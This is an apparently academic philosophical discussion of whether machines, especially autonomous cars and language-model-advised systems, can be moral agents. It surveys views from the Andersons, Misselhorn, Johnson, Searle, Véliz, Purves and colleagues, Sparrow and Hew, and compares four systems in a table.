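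The Andersons separate doing right from being responsible. They think that to act well, a machine must do what people would consider morally correct and justify it by citing an acceptable principle that it follows. They agree that it would need intentionality and some form of free will to be held responsible, but they don't think acting well requires either. Their machine is therefore a moral agent in the weak sense.

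Free will is the vaguest condition on the list. Behdadi and Munthe point out that people who discuss artificial moral agents seldom say whether a choice can be free if earlier causes fully determine it. Many philosophers think it can. If they are right, a car is not unfree merely because a program determines its behaviour. A critic would have to name something else the car lacks, such as an ability to question its own goals.

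### States that do the work of beliefs

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn takes a position between Himma's standard view and that of Floridi and Sanders. She starts from a theory of action that goes back to David Hume, in which a reason for acting combines a belief with an attitude in favour of something. For example, a driver gives a cyclist room because she believes he is close and wants him to be safe.

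A harm-weighing car has states that play similar parts. Its estimate of the cyclist's position works like a belief, and the heavy weight it gives to his risk works like a wish to keep him safe. Together they make the car steer away from him. Misselhorn calls such states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, borrowing from Kendall Walton, who used "quasi-emotion" for the pity a reader feels for Anna Karenina without believing that she exists. The car's quasi-belief functions like a belief, but the car feels nothing, and the state has meaning only because programmers and users give it one.

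A machine with these states can be a functional moral agent, a moral agent in the weak sense. It falls short of full human agency because its moral reasoning covers only a narrow domain, and it can have the emotional side of morality only so far as engineers can copy what emotions do without the feelings. Misselhorn also denies that it is responsible, because responsibility requires free will and genuine intentionality.

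Misselhorn rejects an easier approach based on Daniel Dennett's work. Dennett lets people treat a chess computer as wanting to win whenever this helps them predict its moves, whatever is going on inside. Misselhorn objects that this treats the machine as a black box, so it gives engineers little help in designing one. With her own account, engineers can check what a car's reasons were. If they set the weight on the cyclist's risk to zero and the car passes closer to him, the risk was part of the reason for its path.

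### Judging by behaviour alone

Formosa and Ryan place functional agents that handle moral problems in one domain, such as driving, at level 3a, and general-purpose ones at level 3b. They describe a fully general machine at level 3b as functionally equivalent to a full ethical agent. Such a machine would behave as a good person does in almost any situation, including new ones, but might not be conscious.

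An outsider could not easily tell the difference, because people cannot observe each other's consciousness directly and have to infer it from what others say and do. Linda Johansson concluded in 2010 that a machine showing the signs people normally accept as evidence of beliefs, desires and other mental states should be treated as if it had them.

The moral Turing test of Allen, Varner and Zinser puts this idea into practice. Alan Turing had proposed that a computer should count as thinking if an interrogator could not distinguish it from a person in conversation. Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted a moral version that would avoid the dispute about which ethical theory is correct. They first considered a conversation about morality, but this would favour those who, like Kantians, care about an agent's reasons. A utilitarian can call an action good whatever the agent says about it, and young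 children may behave well without being able to explain why. So they settled on paired descriptions of actions.

They also described a comparative version, meant to set a higher standard than matching humans. The judge says which action in each pair is less moral, and the machine passes if the judge does not pick its actions significantly more often than the person's.

This version no longer fails a car for being unusually patient, but it can pass a car that sometimes acts very badly. If a judge compares 100 pairs and picks the car as less moral in 40 of them, the car passes, even if in one of those 40 it drove away from someone it had injured. Allen, Varner and Zinser recognised that good behaviour elsewhere could hide bad decisions in this way. They also expected people to be less tolerant of a machine's calculated decision to harm someone than of a human's.

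Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried a modified test in 2024. They showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4, without saying which were which. Participants rated the model's answers as better on almost every measure, so it did well by the comparative standard. But when the researchers then asked which answers came from a computer, participants guessed correctly more often than chance, perhaps because those answers seemed better. The model therefore failed the original kind of test. It only had to write about wrongdoing, so the result is not evidence of how it would behave if it controlled anything.

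Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that any test based on imitation is open to deception and that a machine that reasons poorly can pass it. They would rather engineers build machines with transparent reasoning and verify it. Their objection is especially strong for vehicles, because the description "it stopped for a child" fits both a car that estimates the child's risk and a train that brakes for any object on the track. A judge who reads only that description cannot tell whether the machine is an explicit or an implicit ethical agent. An engineer can often find out by inspecting the software or changing the facts in a simulation.

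### Four systems compared

The table applies the eight conditions to four systems. Two of them, the tunnel-fire controller and the harm-weighing car, have so far made their ethical choices only in simulation. The last is an imaginary version of the harm-weighing car in which a language model reads a description of each scene and sets the planner's weights for risk.

| Condition | GoA4 metro | Tunnel-fire controller | Harm-weighing car | Car advised by a language model |
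|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without direct control | Yes: it runs with no staff on board | Yes: it selects where to stop | Yes: it selects its path | Yes: no person approves the path |
| Adapts | No: only people change its rules | Disputed: it handles unforeseen events, but by a fixed method | Disputed: its path changes, but its weights do not | Disputed: its weights change, but the language model does not |
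| Represents moral considerations | No: it stores speeds, signals and door positions | Yes: it predicts casualties | Yes: it estimates each person's risk | Yes: it has the risks and a description of the people |
| Acts because of them | No: its designers did | Disputed: the prediction settles where it stops, but it may have no desires | Disputed: risk affects the path, but it may have no desires | Disputed: as for the other car, and the advice may change nothing |
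| Understands them | No: it has none to understand | No: a casualty is a passenger above a set temperature | No: harm is a number from 0 to 1 | Disputed: it can discuss harm, but perhaps only by following patterns in text |
| Is conscious | No: nothing in its control logic suggests experience | No: simulating a fire gives no sign of feeling anything | No: adding up costs gives no sign of it either | Disputed: there is no agreed test |
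| Has free will | No: it cannot question its rules | No: it cannot question its aim | No: it cannot question its weights | Disputed: it can criticise its aims, but training shaped the criticism |
| Is answerable | No: the operator answers for it | No: its record only helps people investigate | No: people and companies answer for it | Disputed: it can give reasons, but blame may mean nothing to it |

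The entries for adapting depend on the level of abstraction. An observer who looks only at the advised car's planner sees its rules change from one street to the next, while one who also looks at the language model sees a fixed program responding to different scenes. At a level that shows the harm-weighing car's fixed weights, Floridi and Sanders's criteria oddly exclude it as a moral agent, even though it takes account of a cyclist's risk, but include the email filter, which represents nothing about harm.

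Johnson and Misselhorn disagree about what it takes to act because of moral considerations. Misselhorn thinks it is enough for a predicted casualty or a risk to function as a reason, so the controller and the harm-weighing car are narrow functional agents. Johnson would answer that a cost function reflects its designers' desires and that the car has none. Engineers can't settle this by experiment, because the two agree about what the software does.

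For the three systems without a language model, the entries on understanding, consciousness and free will would probably change only under unusual theories, such as those on which very simple systems have some kind of experience. Language models are harder to judge. A model can explain why a broken hip is worse for an old man than for a young one, and can apply a word like "inconsiderate" to a case that nobody has described before. Under Semler's conditions, this could count as moral understanding if it is reliable enough. Himma would also require the model to be conscious, and a fluent answer is poor evidence of consciousness because the model learned from text written by conscious people.

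Even a model that understood harm would not make the whole car a moral agent, because the steering is done by a separate planner that understands nothing. The two would have to work together closely enough for the car to turn away from a cyclist because of what the model understood about her. If the model usually gives the planner the same weights whatever the scene, its understanding doesn't affect how the car treats her.

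The metro, the controller and the harm-weighing car therefore do not meet Himma's conditions, and nobody has shown that the advised car does. The controller comes close to meeting the Andersons' standard, because it can output the predicted number of deaths as the justification for where it stopped.

### Asking which practices should include machines

Behdadi and Munthe think this kind of debate has reached a dead end. They found that participants mean different things by "moral agent" and so disagree less than they suppose. Floridi and Sanders can call a car the source of an evil, and Himma can deny that the car is blameworthy, without contradicting each other. Settling the debate would also not answer practical questions, such as what to do with a car that has hurt someone.

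One proposal is to ask how far machines ought to take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of asking what a moral agent is and whether machines qualify. The answer would depend on ethical considerations, including how valuable the machine's work is, what harm it might do and how its inclusion would affect people.

After a collision, whether to treat an autonomous car like a human driver could depend on the practice in question. Investigators ask a human driver for an explanation, and they have good reason to ask the same of a car if its record shows what actually led to its path. Authorities may suspend a driver's licence to protect others, and they can take a car off the road for the same reason. Blaming the car, however, would do nothing for the victim and could draw attention away from the people who can change the software.

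Behdadi and Munthe also discuss how machines might be included more over time. They think a child is a better comparison than Sullins's guide dog for very advanced machines that learn, because adults give children more responsibility as they develop.

Any rule for inclusion faces what Behdadi and Munthe call a demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep all machines out may also exclude some human beings who ought to be included, and a looser one may let in machines for no good ethical reason. For instance, a rule that admits anyone who can state and apply a moral principle might admit a chatbot and exclude an adult who has lost the ability to speak. Behdadi and Munthe admit they do not know how serious this problem is.

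They also suggest that when in doubt, people should treat a machine as a moral agent, because wrongly excluding a real one would be worse. This argument is less convincing for vehicles. If regulators had accepted the Cruise car as a moral agent, the company could have used that as an excuse, and the pedestrian would have suffered for the mistake.

The older questions still matter under Behdadi and Munthe's approach. Whether blaming a car is pointless depends on whether it can feel blame or change because of it, which are facts about the car. Behdadi and Munthe accept this and would still use the traditional conditions as reasons for or against including a machine in a particular practice. For example, a court that let a car's software explain a crash would need to know whether the software could represent the victim's risk.

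## Arguments that artificial moral agency is impossible

A court could use a car's record of the victim's risk without treating the car as a moral agent. Several philosophers argue that no machine could be a moral agent in the strong sense, however good its software. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* argues this from the halting problem, and other writers argue it from the claim that morality can't be reduced to rules. Six further arguments are each based on something people have and machines are said to lack: aims of their own, understanding, feelings, moral reasons, a life that gives their words weight, or rules that nobody else gave them.

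### Aims that come from somebody else

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson compared computers with five conditions philosophers normally set for an action. A car that brakes for a cyclist meets four of them: it moves, something inside it causes the movement, the movement has an effect, and the effect is on someone who can be hurt. The remaining condition requires mental states, including an "intending to act". Suppose John and Jack both want to stop Mary from doing something terrible, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. Johnson explains the difference by saying that John freely formed an intention to act and Jack did not.

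Her argument runs as follows:

1. A moral agent forms intentions to act, and these arise from its freedom.
2. A computer's aims come from the people who design and use it.
3. Learning does not change this, because the computer learns in the way they programmed it to learn.
4. So a computer forms no such intentions and can never be a moral agent by itself.

One of her examples is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She takes the same view of a program that breaks into computers and learns which methods work best. Its makers may not know exactly how it does this, but they took a risk when they released it. By this reasoning, a driverless taxi that learns to leave cyclists more room is still carrying out its makers' aims.

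Human aims have outside causes too. A girl may want to become a doctor because her parents praised her for bandaging her dolls, and she chose neither her parents nor the temperament that made her enjoy the praise. Most people would still say the ambition is hers. Johnson needs to explain which outside causes prevent an aim from being someone's own. It can't be enough that somebody produced the aim on purpose, since the girl's parents may have done that. A more promising test is whether she can examine the ambition and give it up, but a machine might one day pass it.

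Johnson would probably answer that the girl is free and the machine is not. Her argument therefore depends on her first premise, and the point about designers only supports it. But she admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious. She also says that people have no way of knowing whether the unpredictability of some computers, such as neural networks, resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. If so, she can conclude only that nobody has shown a computer to be free, which leaves open whether one ever will be.

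She is more convincing when she argues that computers are "moral entities", even though they are not moral agents. People design them to behave in certain ways, so, unlike a falling rock, they are never morally neutral. Reiter and colleagues report that Amanda Sharkey uses the same term, because people are always involved at some point in creating or training a machine. Their involvement is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it does not show that the machine could never share the responsibility, since parents also help form adults who are responsible for their own actions.

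### Symbols without understanding

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, was about understanding language. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply that the rules prescribe, and passes it back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

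The example carries over easily to moral concepts. Suppose the people outside describe a driver who knocked down a cyclist and left him lying in the road. The man passes back characters that mean "That was cruel, and she should have called an ambulance." He does not know that the story is about a cyclist, let alone what makes the driver's behaviour cruel. The argument is then:

1. A program handles symbols by their form and not by their meaning.
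2. A person could carry out every step of a program that answers moral questions without understanding a single moral concept in them.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding those concepts.
4. A moral agent in the strong sense has to understand them.
5. So no machine becomes a moral agent just by running a program.

The argument depends on the inference that if the man does not understand cruelty, neither does the program. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever does a certain job in a system, reply that the man is only one part of the room. If anything in the example understands cruelty, they say, it is the whole system, including the rulebook and the man's notes, just as a person can understand cruelty although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand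 Chinese. A functionalist can say that the man's head would then contain two systems, and that he can report on only one of them.

The picture of a man with a book also understates how much calculation the program requires. A language model with 100 billion parameters makes roughly 200 billion calculations for each word or part of a word. At one calculation a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word of his verdict on the driver. People have no experience of anything like this, so their feeling that the room contains no understanding is weak evidence, as the opposite feeling would be.

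If the functionalists are right, moral agency depends on what moral concepts do inside the machine. In the Munich planner, harm is a number that does little except affect the car's path. In a language model, "cruel" is connected with a wide range of situations, excuses and feelings that people have written about. In 2026, Sauter and Schirmer found an internal pattern that affects how models respond to context, which is part of what moral sensitivity does in a person. But *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, from the same year, found that verdicts shifted with a story's point of view, and someone with a firm grasp of cruelty should not be so easy to sway.

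Searle thought that an artificial machine could think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like a human one. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis that defends the possibility of artificial moral agents, opens with a passage in which he says that people are machines that think. Even if his argument is sound, it rules out only moral agency that comes solely from running a program.

### Values without feeling

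In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but experiences nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asked whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity and insult people as humans do, but would never feel empathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, such as choosing whom to hire. She argues that neither can be a moral agent:

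1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and is answerable to others for what it does.
2. Something can have a moral reason only if it cares about what is at stake, and it can care only if it can feel pleasure and pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

The argument depends on the claim that caring requires feeling. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they know what some pain is like.

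This argument excludes present systems if they lack sentience, and nothing about a trajectory planner suggests that it feels anything. It excludes all machines only if no machine could be sentient, which Véliz does not prove. She suggests that sentience might require a biological body, because a racing heart and goose bumps are part of how people feel. She also accepts that machines might one day be similar enough to people to warrant caution. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an algorithm is sentient, which is reasonable today but does not show that no one could ever meet it.

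Her claim about caring is also open to question. She argues that intelligence is not enough for moral agency because some psychopaths have a high IQ but feel no remorse and, in her view, cannot appreciate morality. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so if they are not moral agents, they lack something other than sentience, perhaps moral emotions. Researchers also disagree about what psychopaths can grasp. Some findings suggest that they recognise moral facts but are not moved by them. If so, it is possible to understand morality without caring about it, and an unfeeling machine might do the same. Jen Semler, who thinks that moral agency does not require consciousness, could accept such a machine as a moral agent if it also responded to moral reasons.

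A functionalist would ask why it isn't enough for a machine to behave like a good person in every situation. Véliz replies that engineers may never manage to build such a machine, because they can only program substitutes for moral reasons. A robot with the rule "do not make people cry" would behave well until it had to vaccinate a child. She is more worried that designers will escape blame if people treat algorithms as moral agents. Regulators should take this worry seriously, but the bad effects of believing that a machine is an agent wouldn't make the belief false. The law could also recognise a machine as an agent and still hold its makers liable, just as it can hold an employer liable for what an employee does.

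Language models have weakened one of Véliz's supporting points. She wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, however, stating the benefits of breaking a moral rule changed most models' answers without any reprogramming. Giving older models a political persona also changed their answers, even though a persona is not a reason. Models can therefore respond to reasons without reliably distinguishing good ones from irrelevant ones. Véliz could add that a model without feelings does not care about any reasons.

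According to Reiter and colleagues, Sharkey similarly argues that machines decide only as if they cared about human lives, so words like "ethical" cannot meaningfully apply to their decisions. This claim is stronger than saying that machines are not responsible. A hospital's rule for allocating kidneys does not care about anyone either, but people can meaningfully call it fair or unfair.

### Choosing for the right reasons

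Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, made two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that machines cannot exercise moral judgment, because nobody can codify it. The other would apply even to a weapon that always made the same choice as a good soldier:

1. When someone decides who will live or die, it matters morally that they decide for the right reasons.
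2. To act for a reason, an agent must treat something as a reason, for instance by believing that it counts in favour of the action.
3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. So something is always morally wrong with a machine's life-or-death choice, even if a good person would have chosen the same.

They support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but he does it out of racism. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, and the authors compare an autonomous weapon to the sociopath.

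The third premise is that machines cannot act for moral reasons. Misselhorn's account of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires offers a way to deny this, since it allows the risk to a cyclist, as stored by the car, to function as a reason. Purves and colleagues would say that the car only follows a calculation and does not treat the risk as a reason. They had in mind narrow systems that could not hold a conversation. A language model can name a consideration, compare it with others and refer to it again when it recommends an action. That looks more like treating something as a reason, provided the stated consideration influences the recommendation.

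A critic could also accept that weapons have no reasons but deny that this is a moral defect. Unlike the racist soldier, who has bad motives, the weapon has none. A crash barrier also saves drivers without acting for the right reasons, and nobody objects to it. The authors can answer that a barrier makes no choice. Oddly, this implies that a landmine that could identify and spare civilians would face an objection that an ordinary landmine avoids, because only the improved one would choose whom to kill. The authors accept this result, but would weigh the objection against the civilians spared.

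Purves and colleagues recognised that an argument against autonomous weapons might also prohibit machines that most people welcome, including driverless cars, because a car that has to choose between lives would also be choosing without the right reasons. But they treated this as a strong reason against using such a machine that enough benefit could outweigh. They expected cars to bring that benefit by making fewer factual mistakes and driving errors, not by making better moral choices.

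Suppose automated cars reduced a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, and the software had chosen between people in two of the remaining 60 deaths. The objection would apply to those two choices, and saving 40 lives could easily outweigh it. This defence is harder to make for an autonomous weapon because choosing whom to kill is a large part of its function.

The three authors also noted that asking what a driverless car should do may sound as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. It may be more precise to ask what the programmers should have designed the car to do. That question makes sense even if cars have no reasons of their own, and engineers and regulators can answer it.

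### A dilemma that belongs to someone

The objections so far concern what goes on inside a machine. Sparrow (2021), drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that these objections overlook the place of ethics in a human life.

In Sparrow's main example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years with a lower quality of life. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he installs an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

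Sparrow compares Adam with two people who have ordinary problems. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles lets a good garage decide how to repair his car. Both act sensibly, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they relied on a good source. Adam cannot do the same, because the decision remains his whoever advises him. Any remorse he feels later will be about what he did.

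For Sparrow, a person facing a moral dilemma must do more than reach the correct answer. Adam has to take the decision seriously and think it through himself. His thinking may be deep or shallow, compassionate or mean, and these qualities are part of what makes his response good or bad, apart from whether they lead him to the right answer. His response may also change how he and other people see him.

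Adam can ask for advice, but its weight depends on who gives it. Someone who has had to make the same decision about a parent may have "something to say", while someone else saying the same words may not. Sparrow calls this moral authority. It comes from a person's life and character, and others recognise it partly in their face and voice. He says that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel.

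His argument against moral machines can be put this way:

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular individual, who must answer for it and could feel remorse.
2. People can make sense of someone's remorse or wisdom only if that individual's life and bodily expressions let them tell the real thing from an imitation.
3. Machines have neither the lives nor the bodies for this.
4. So a machine never faces a moral decision of its own, and its advice never has moral authority.

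The conclusion about machines depends on the second premise. Sparrow argues that no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether that output reflects its internal state. He thinks that if people cannot tell a wise machine from a foolish one, neither word applies to machines.

But people can recognise wisdom in someone whose face is paralysed and who communicates by typing. Sparrow could answer that people know this person has lived a human life. But then the person's history matters more than their body, and a machine can have a history too. If one advisory system had helped families for 20 years and another had repeatedly given callous advice, people would have some basis for telling them apart. Sparrow would call this reliability rather than authority, and the distinction is real for a choice like Adam's.

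Advice also does not always depend on its source for its value. An anonymous note might point out that Adam is thinking about his own guilt and has forgotten what his father would want. If that is true, it is useful whoever wrote it. Sparrow accepts that anyone can offer a new way to frame a dilemma, but he thinks such advice often fails to move people. The participants in Aharoni's study who preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations could apparently judge the content without knowing anything about the author's life, though rating an answer in a survey is much easier than acting on it at a father's bedside.

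Adam would have made much the same mistake if he had obeyed a wise friend without thinking. The example is therefore good evidence that people should not hand over certain decisions, but weaker evidence about what a machine could decide for itself. It also depends on Adam being the patient's son. An official who writes the rules for allocating donated organs faces a moral question too, but should not let personal history affect who receives a kidney. Deciding how closely cars may pass cyclists is more like the official's task than Adam's. Sparrow's account does not fit such decisions well, because they ought to be impersonal.

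Sparrow says that a machine could feel remorse only if people could understand how guilt could blight its life or forgiveness transform it. He limits his conclusion to the foreseeable future but struggles to imagine that this could ever happen. He suspects that if it did, it would be unclear whether the thing was still a machine. The stronger conclusion, that no machine could ever feel remorse, is therefore partly a matter of definition, because anything that became capable of remorse might no longer count as a machine.

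Engineers could try to make machines respond to blame, which is a more modest goal than making them feel remorse. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so a useful one should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. Sparrow would regard such a response as a shallow imitation of ethics, and Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would be only a performance. But if a car became more careful after people blamed it for frightening a cyclist, other cyclists would benefit even if the car felt no remorse.

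### Rules that people supply

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, makes a claim about technology that later developments can test:

1. An artificial agent deserves moral praise only if its rules for behaviour, and the mechanisms that supply those rules, do not come entirely from external humans.
2. With foreseeable technology, they do come entirely from external humans.
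3. So artificial agents will bear no responsibility for their behaviour, and humans will bear all of it.

The argument depends on the requirement about mechanisms. Without it, many trained systems would already be exceptions, because nobody writes the rules that an end-to-end driving network learns from recordings.

Engineers still choose the recordings, the training method and the measure of success. Developers of language models sometimes use one model to grade another's answers and use the grades in training, so people shape the individual rules less directly. But people choose the grading model and write its instructions. If Hew's requirement means that humans must not have designed the whole learning process, these systems do not meet it.

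The word "entirely" allows a weaker reading, on which some trained systems meet the requirement. A car that learns from near misses, for example, gets part of its behaviour from cyclists who did not intend to teach it anything. But a thermostat that learns when a family is at home also meets the requirement on this reading, and nobody thinks it deserves moral praise. Meeting the requirement can therefore be at most one condition among several for moral agency.

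The stricter reading also needs a defence. Like Johnson, Hew needs to explain why the origin of an agent's rules matters in addition to what the agent can do with them. *Artificial Moral Agency* has a chapter on evolving artificial moral agents instead of programming them. If software evolved over millions of generations in a simulated world, and nobody planned how it learned, its rules would owe less to human choices than a language model's do, but that alone would not make it praiseworthy. And if two machines behaved, understood and felt in exactly the same way, it would be strange to praise only the one that had evolved.

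Present vehicles give little reason to reject Hew's conclusion, because companies decide how their cars learn, when to stop training them and when to put them on the road. A 2025 review by Reiter and colleagues adds a different reason for leaving responsibility with people. It reports Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's view that artificial agents cannot take moral responsibility because they lack reflective self-control. This argument concerns what a system can do rather than where its behaviour comes from, so researchers could at least look for the ability in a new system. A language model that criticises its own answer and corrects it does something similar in a small way, though often only because a user asked it to.

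### How far each argument reaches

The authors draw conclusions of different strengths, and the replies weaken some of them more than others:

| Argument | Conclusion drawn | What it supports after the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson: no intentions of its own | Impossible in principle | Unproven, since nobody knows whether a machine could have the relevant freedom |
| Searle: no understanding | Impossible in principle for a program alone, but not for every machine | Unproven, since philosophers still disagree about functionalism |
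| Véliz: no feeling | Impossible without sentience | Impossible for current designs if they feel nothing and caring requires feeling |
| Purves and colleagues: no moral reasons | Impossible in principle | Impossible for current designs if acting for a reason takes more than a state that does the same job |
| Sparrow: no moral authority or remorse | Impossible for the foreseeable future, and probably for good | Impossible for current designs if moral agency requires a capacity for remorse |
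| Hew: rules supplied by people | Impossible with foreseeable technology | Impossible for current designs if people must not have designed the learning process |

The entries about current designs are conditional, but the conditions are easier to accept for some machines than for others. Hardly anyone thinks a metro train or a trajectory planner feels remorse. It is less clear whether language models do, because they can write fluently about regret, though this is poor evidence that they feel it.

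None of the six arguments proves that every possible machine must lack moral agency. Proving this would require showing both that moral agents need a certain property and that nothing artificial could have it. Véliz and Sparrow argue mainly for the first claim and offer less support for the second, which Searle expressly denies.

### What the arguments mean for explicit ethics

A machine can represent ethics explicitly without being a moral agent in the strong sense. If sound, some arguments that artificial moral agency is impossible would rule out even this explicit representation.

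The halting-problem argument is one argument that artificial moral agency is impossible, although *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* applies it only to machines that learn their moral principles from examples. The argument that nobody can codify morality would apply more widely, because it would rule out software with a complete set of moral rules. But a planner with a limit on the risk to cyclists does not need a complete set. If no finite procedure could match good moral judgment, the planner would sometimes be wrong, but it would still represent a moral consideration.

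Johnson's argument does not rule out explicit ethics, because designers can set up a car to weigh a cyclist's risk even if all its aims come from them. Searle's argument does not either, because the man in the room can follow a rule that puts pedestrians before property without understanding what a pedestrian is. Hew assumes that people supply a machine's rules, and they could supply ethical ones.

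Véliz appears to disagree, because she treats Moor's explicit and full ethical agents as a single category. She thinks a machine would need sentience to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. But she also says that values in an unfeeling AI would at most be items on a list, perhaps with a number for their weight. This roughly describes the Munich planner, which uses such numbers to choose a path. Her objection is to calling the planner an ethical agent, which doesn't prevent engineers from building it.

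Formosa and Ryan think that engineers could probably already build the simple utilitarian car they describe, and that it would not need to be conscious. They add that even Steve Torrance, who argues that only organic beings could be conscious, accepts that people could build explicit agents of this kind.

Sparrow denies that ethics textbooks or interviews with ethicists contain a body of ethical truths that engineers could use to train a machine to be ethical. If he is right, engineers could not defend a car's choices by saying that it had learned ethics from experts. But he accepts that people can design machines that do better or worse at goals set in advance. A regulator could still set a limit on the risk to each road user and take personal responsibility for it.

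Purves and colleagues' argument about reasons gives engineers a moral reason to hesitate over explicit ethics, but does not make it impossible. A car that compares possible victims chooses among them, and on their view it does so without the right reasons, whereas a car that always brakes in its lane makes no such choice. Like the landmine that spares civilians, the car that compares victims faces an objection that a simpler design avoids, so it would have to save enough people to outweigh that objection.
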